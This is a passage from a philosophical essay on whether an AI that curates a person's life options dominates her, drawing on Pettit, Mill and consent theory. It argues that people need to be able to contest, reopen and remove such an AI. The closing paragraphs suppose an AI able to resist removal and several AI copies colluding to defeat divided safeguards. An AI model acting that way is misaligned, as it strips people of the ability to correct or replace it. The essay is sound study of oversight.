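Luck's revised first step seems right, since few people value freedom so highly that they would allow a war of extermination to preserve it. Luck's argument may justify the AI in having power over Mara, but it counts against how the AI has used that power. The war in the example has victims, and Luck says that even an unjust harm may be too small to justify interfering, as when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly. A ruler that gave people as much freedom as it rightly could would hardly forbid them to keep a lighthouse. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

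### Handing over the decision

Bales's basketball players agreed to have a coach, and perhaps Mara could agree to have a menu-setter. Pettit's theory allows for this up to a point. He holds that an obstacle doesn't reduce a person's freedom if it is subject to her own will, but that it can if she merely welcomes it, because welcoming something isn't the same as controlling it.

Suppose Mara asks a friend to look after her savings and return them only on a week's notice. The friend limits what she can spend, but only on her instructions, which she can change. If she had instead given the friend the money for good, to pay out as the friend thought best, the friend would have power over what she could spend, though Mara had chosen to give the friend that power.

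Precommitment resembles the first arrangement because the person's wants determine the limits. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast until they had passed the Sirens, so that he could hear them and survive. Mara could similarly ask the AI to take the ship off her menu because she doesn't trust herself to stay with her children. If she instead tells it to remove whatever it thinks best, the AI decides on the limits, and her wants may then adjust to them.

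Mikhail Valdman's *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), which *Autonomy and Orthonomy* mentions among criticisms of autonomy and related values, discusses handing one's decisions to a better manager. Valdman doubts the value of sovereignty, so he would presumably see no loss if Mara did this, as long as the manager followed her deepest commitments. Many people already hand over decisions on a small scale when they let an accountant decide how to arrange their taxes.

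But the accountant's client can inspect the accounts and hire someone else. Someone who agrees with Valdman can treat the power to dismiss a manager as insurance, which would be worthless if the manager were certain never to fail. Someone who values sovereignty would want to keep the power even then. In practice, both have a reason to keep it, since nobody could know that a manager will never fail. If the manager has helped to shape Mara's standards, she is worse placed than most to judge how reliable the manager is.

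Mill thought that society shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because society respects his choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice gives up all further use of it. On both Mill's view and Enoch's account of consent, Mara's consent does least to justify the AI's power if she signs over everything permanently. People who join an army or a religious order also bind themselves, but usually either the commitment is limited in time or someone other than the person in command can release them.

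### What agreement leaves unsettled

If the AI asked Mara at forty whether she approves of the arrangement, she would probably say yes. But she has lived with 12 options for twenty years, and Laurin found that people come to view some restrictions more favorably within days of their taking effect. This raises the kind of circularity that worried Pettigrew. Her agreement is supposed to make the AI's power legitimate, but it may carry less weight if the AI wronged her by using that power to shape what she wants.

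Asking Mara before the arrangement starts avoids this circle, but she then has to judge something she hasn't tried, on behalf of an older self who may see it differently. If she could lose her job by displeasing the AI, she also has a reason, like Pettit's flatterer, to approve of it whatever she thinks. This matters even if she doesn't feel afraid, since Pettit's test is whether she has good reason for fear or deference.

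Better evidence would come from people who had lived under the arrangement, regained all 400 options for a few years, and could then choose freely whether to go back. If most of them went back, and would still do so after learning how the AI selected the options, their approval would deserve a good deal of weight. Nussbaum relied on such evidence when she noted that women who learn to read don't want to return to illiteracy. But no one can collect this evidence if the AI never reopens an option.

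Mara may also have chosen the AI that sets her options from options that someone else set. On the earlier scale of safety, she would most like 60 and would be at 30 without any AI. A committee offers her two AIs, one that would manage her life to reach 85 and another that would manage it to reach 90. She chooses the one that aims at 85, because it is 25 points from her ideal and having no AI would leave her 30 points away. She has agreed to that AI rather than the other one, but she hasn't agreed that these should be the only two on offer, any more than Enoch's teenager agreed to be unable to compose. If she could have nominated a third AI, she might have got 60.

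Letting her choose the committee as well doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to decide who can stand for it. Consent can't cover every earlier decision, and it doesn't for governments either. Pettit argues that a state doesn't dominate people merely by existing, because no agent set up or maintains the worldwide system of states that makes living under one unavoidable. For him, what matters is whether citizens share control over what the state does. His argument about the state's existence applies less well to an AI that a company or a committee deliberately put in place. But his point about control suggests that people can escape the regress if they can change the shortlist later, even though they didn't draw up the first one.

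The same problem is worse for later generations. Suppose that every adult votes for the AI. A century later, almost all of those voters are dead, and almost everyone living under the arrangement was born into it or was a child when it began. Mara may be one of them. Her grandparents could agree to limits on their own lives, but it's hard to see how they could agree to limits on hers. Parents decide many things for their children, but the children normally grow up and take over those decisions. People born under the AI are also the most likely to have adapted, and there is no record of what they wanted before.

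Everyone is born under laws they didn't vote for, so this difficulty would prove too much if it showed that only unanimous and freshly renewed consent could justify power. Democracies let each generation repeal the laws it dislikes, without asking it to ratify the whole legal system. Similarly, an old agreement burdens the people who inherit it less if they can get out of it.

### What control would require

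For the AI to serve Mara without dominating her, her continuing control over it matters more than her agreement at the start. Pettit says citizens can control a government by limiting how it uses its power, contesting its decisions, and selecting who holds office. These forms of control suggest that the AI must give reasons, that Mara must be able to reopen the options it removed, and that there must be a way to end the arrangement.

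The AI would have to tell Mara that it removed the ship, and why, in terms that she can assess. Pettit asks governments to justify their measures by considerations that people on all sides accept as relevant. Mara can dispute "You would probably be lonely at sea, as you were during your year abroad," but not a score that she can't interpret. An AI that knows her well could also find a persuasive reason for almost anything, so she needs sources of information that don't depend on it. Pettit mentions an independent press and agencies such as a statistics bureau. In Mara's case, somebody other than the AI could keep the list of all 400 lives and a record of what she wanted before the AI removed any.

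**Reopening.** Mara would need a right to get a removed option back. If the AI decides on each request, it is still the doorkeeper, and she still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. It could advise her and perhaps make her wait a month, as long as it could not extend the wait. Some options might stay closed because they would harm other people or because nobody can afford to keep them open, but those limits should come from general rules that Mara has a share in making. Pettit suggests that a person who loses out under a law should be able to regard it as tough luck, not as the work of a will hostile or indifferent to her interests. That would be a reasonable attitude to a ban she had voted against and had a fair chance of defeating, but it is much harder to take towards an AI's private judgement about her.

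Mara needs to be able to leave the arrangement on her own, and enough people together need to be able to remove the AI. Being able to leave helps her little if the outcome of refusing is terrible, for instance because the AI also runs the only hospital. Voting to remove the AI would also achieve little if nobody remembers how to run the hospital without it, a real possibility given Krook's worry about lost skills. Pettit proposes that people should be able to amend the framework itself, though not in ways that let one group exclude others from power, and to overthrow it if it fails, ideally peacefully. For an AI, this would mean testing from time to time whether a replacement for it works.

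Each of these is much weaker without the others. If the AI explains itself but Mara can do nothing about it, the AI still rules her in the way Sparrow describes. If she can reopen options but nobody can remove the AI, it may be able to change the rules for reopening them. If she can only end the whole arrangement, she may have to give up her doctor to get the ship.

Sparrow could object that a superintelligence would let people remove it only because it was willing to, so they would still depend on its goodwill. But in most countries the soldiers could overthrow the government if they all agreed to, and civilians similarly rely on their not doing so. If that is enough to make civilians unfree, then hardly anyone has ever been free, which is close to what Carter and Shnayderman accuse republicans of implying. If it isn't enough, the reason is presumably that no single soldier can do much alone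 and many of the others would resist a coup.

A similar safeguard for Mara would divide the work among several AI systems and institutions, so that no one of them could select her options, judge her appeals and also resist removal. It would work only if the systems didn't act together, which may be harder to ensure with copies of one program than with soldiers who come from different families and towns. If a single AI could defeat everyone combined, people would have to rely on its goodwill. Pettit would call them unfree even if that goodwill never failed, while Carter and Kramer would ask how likely it was to fail.
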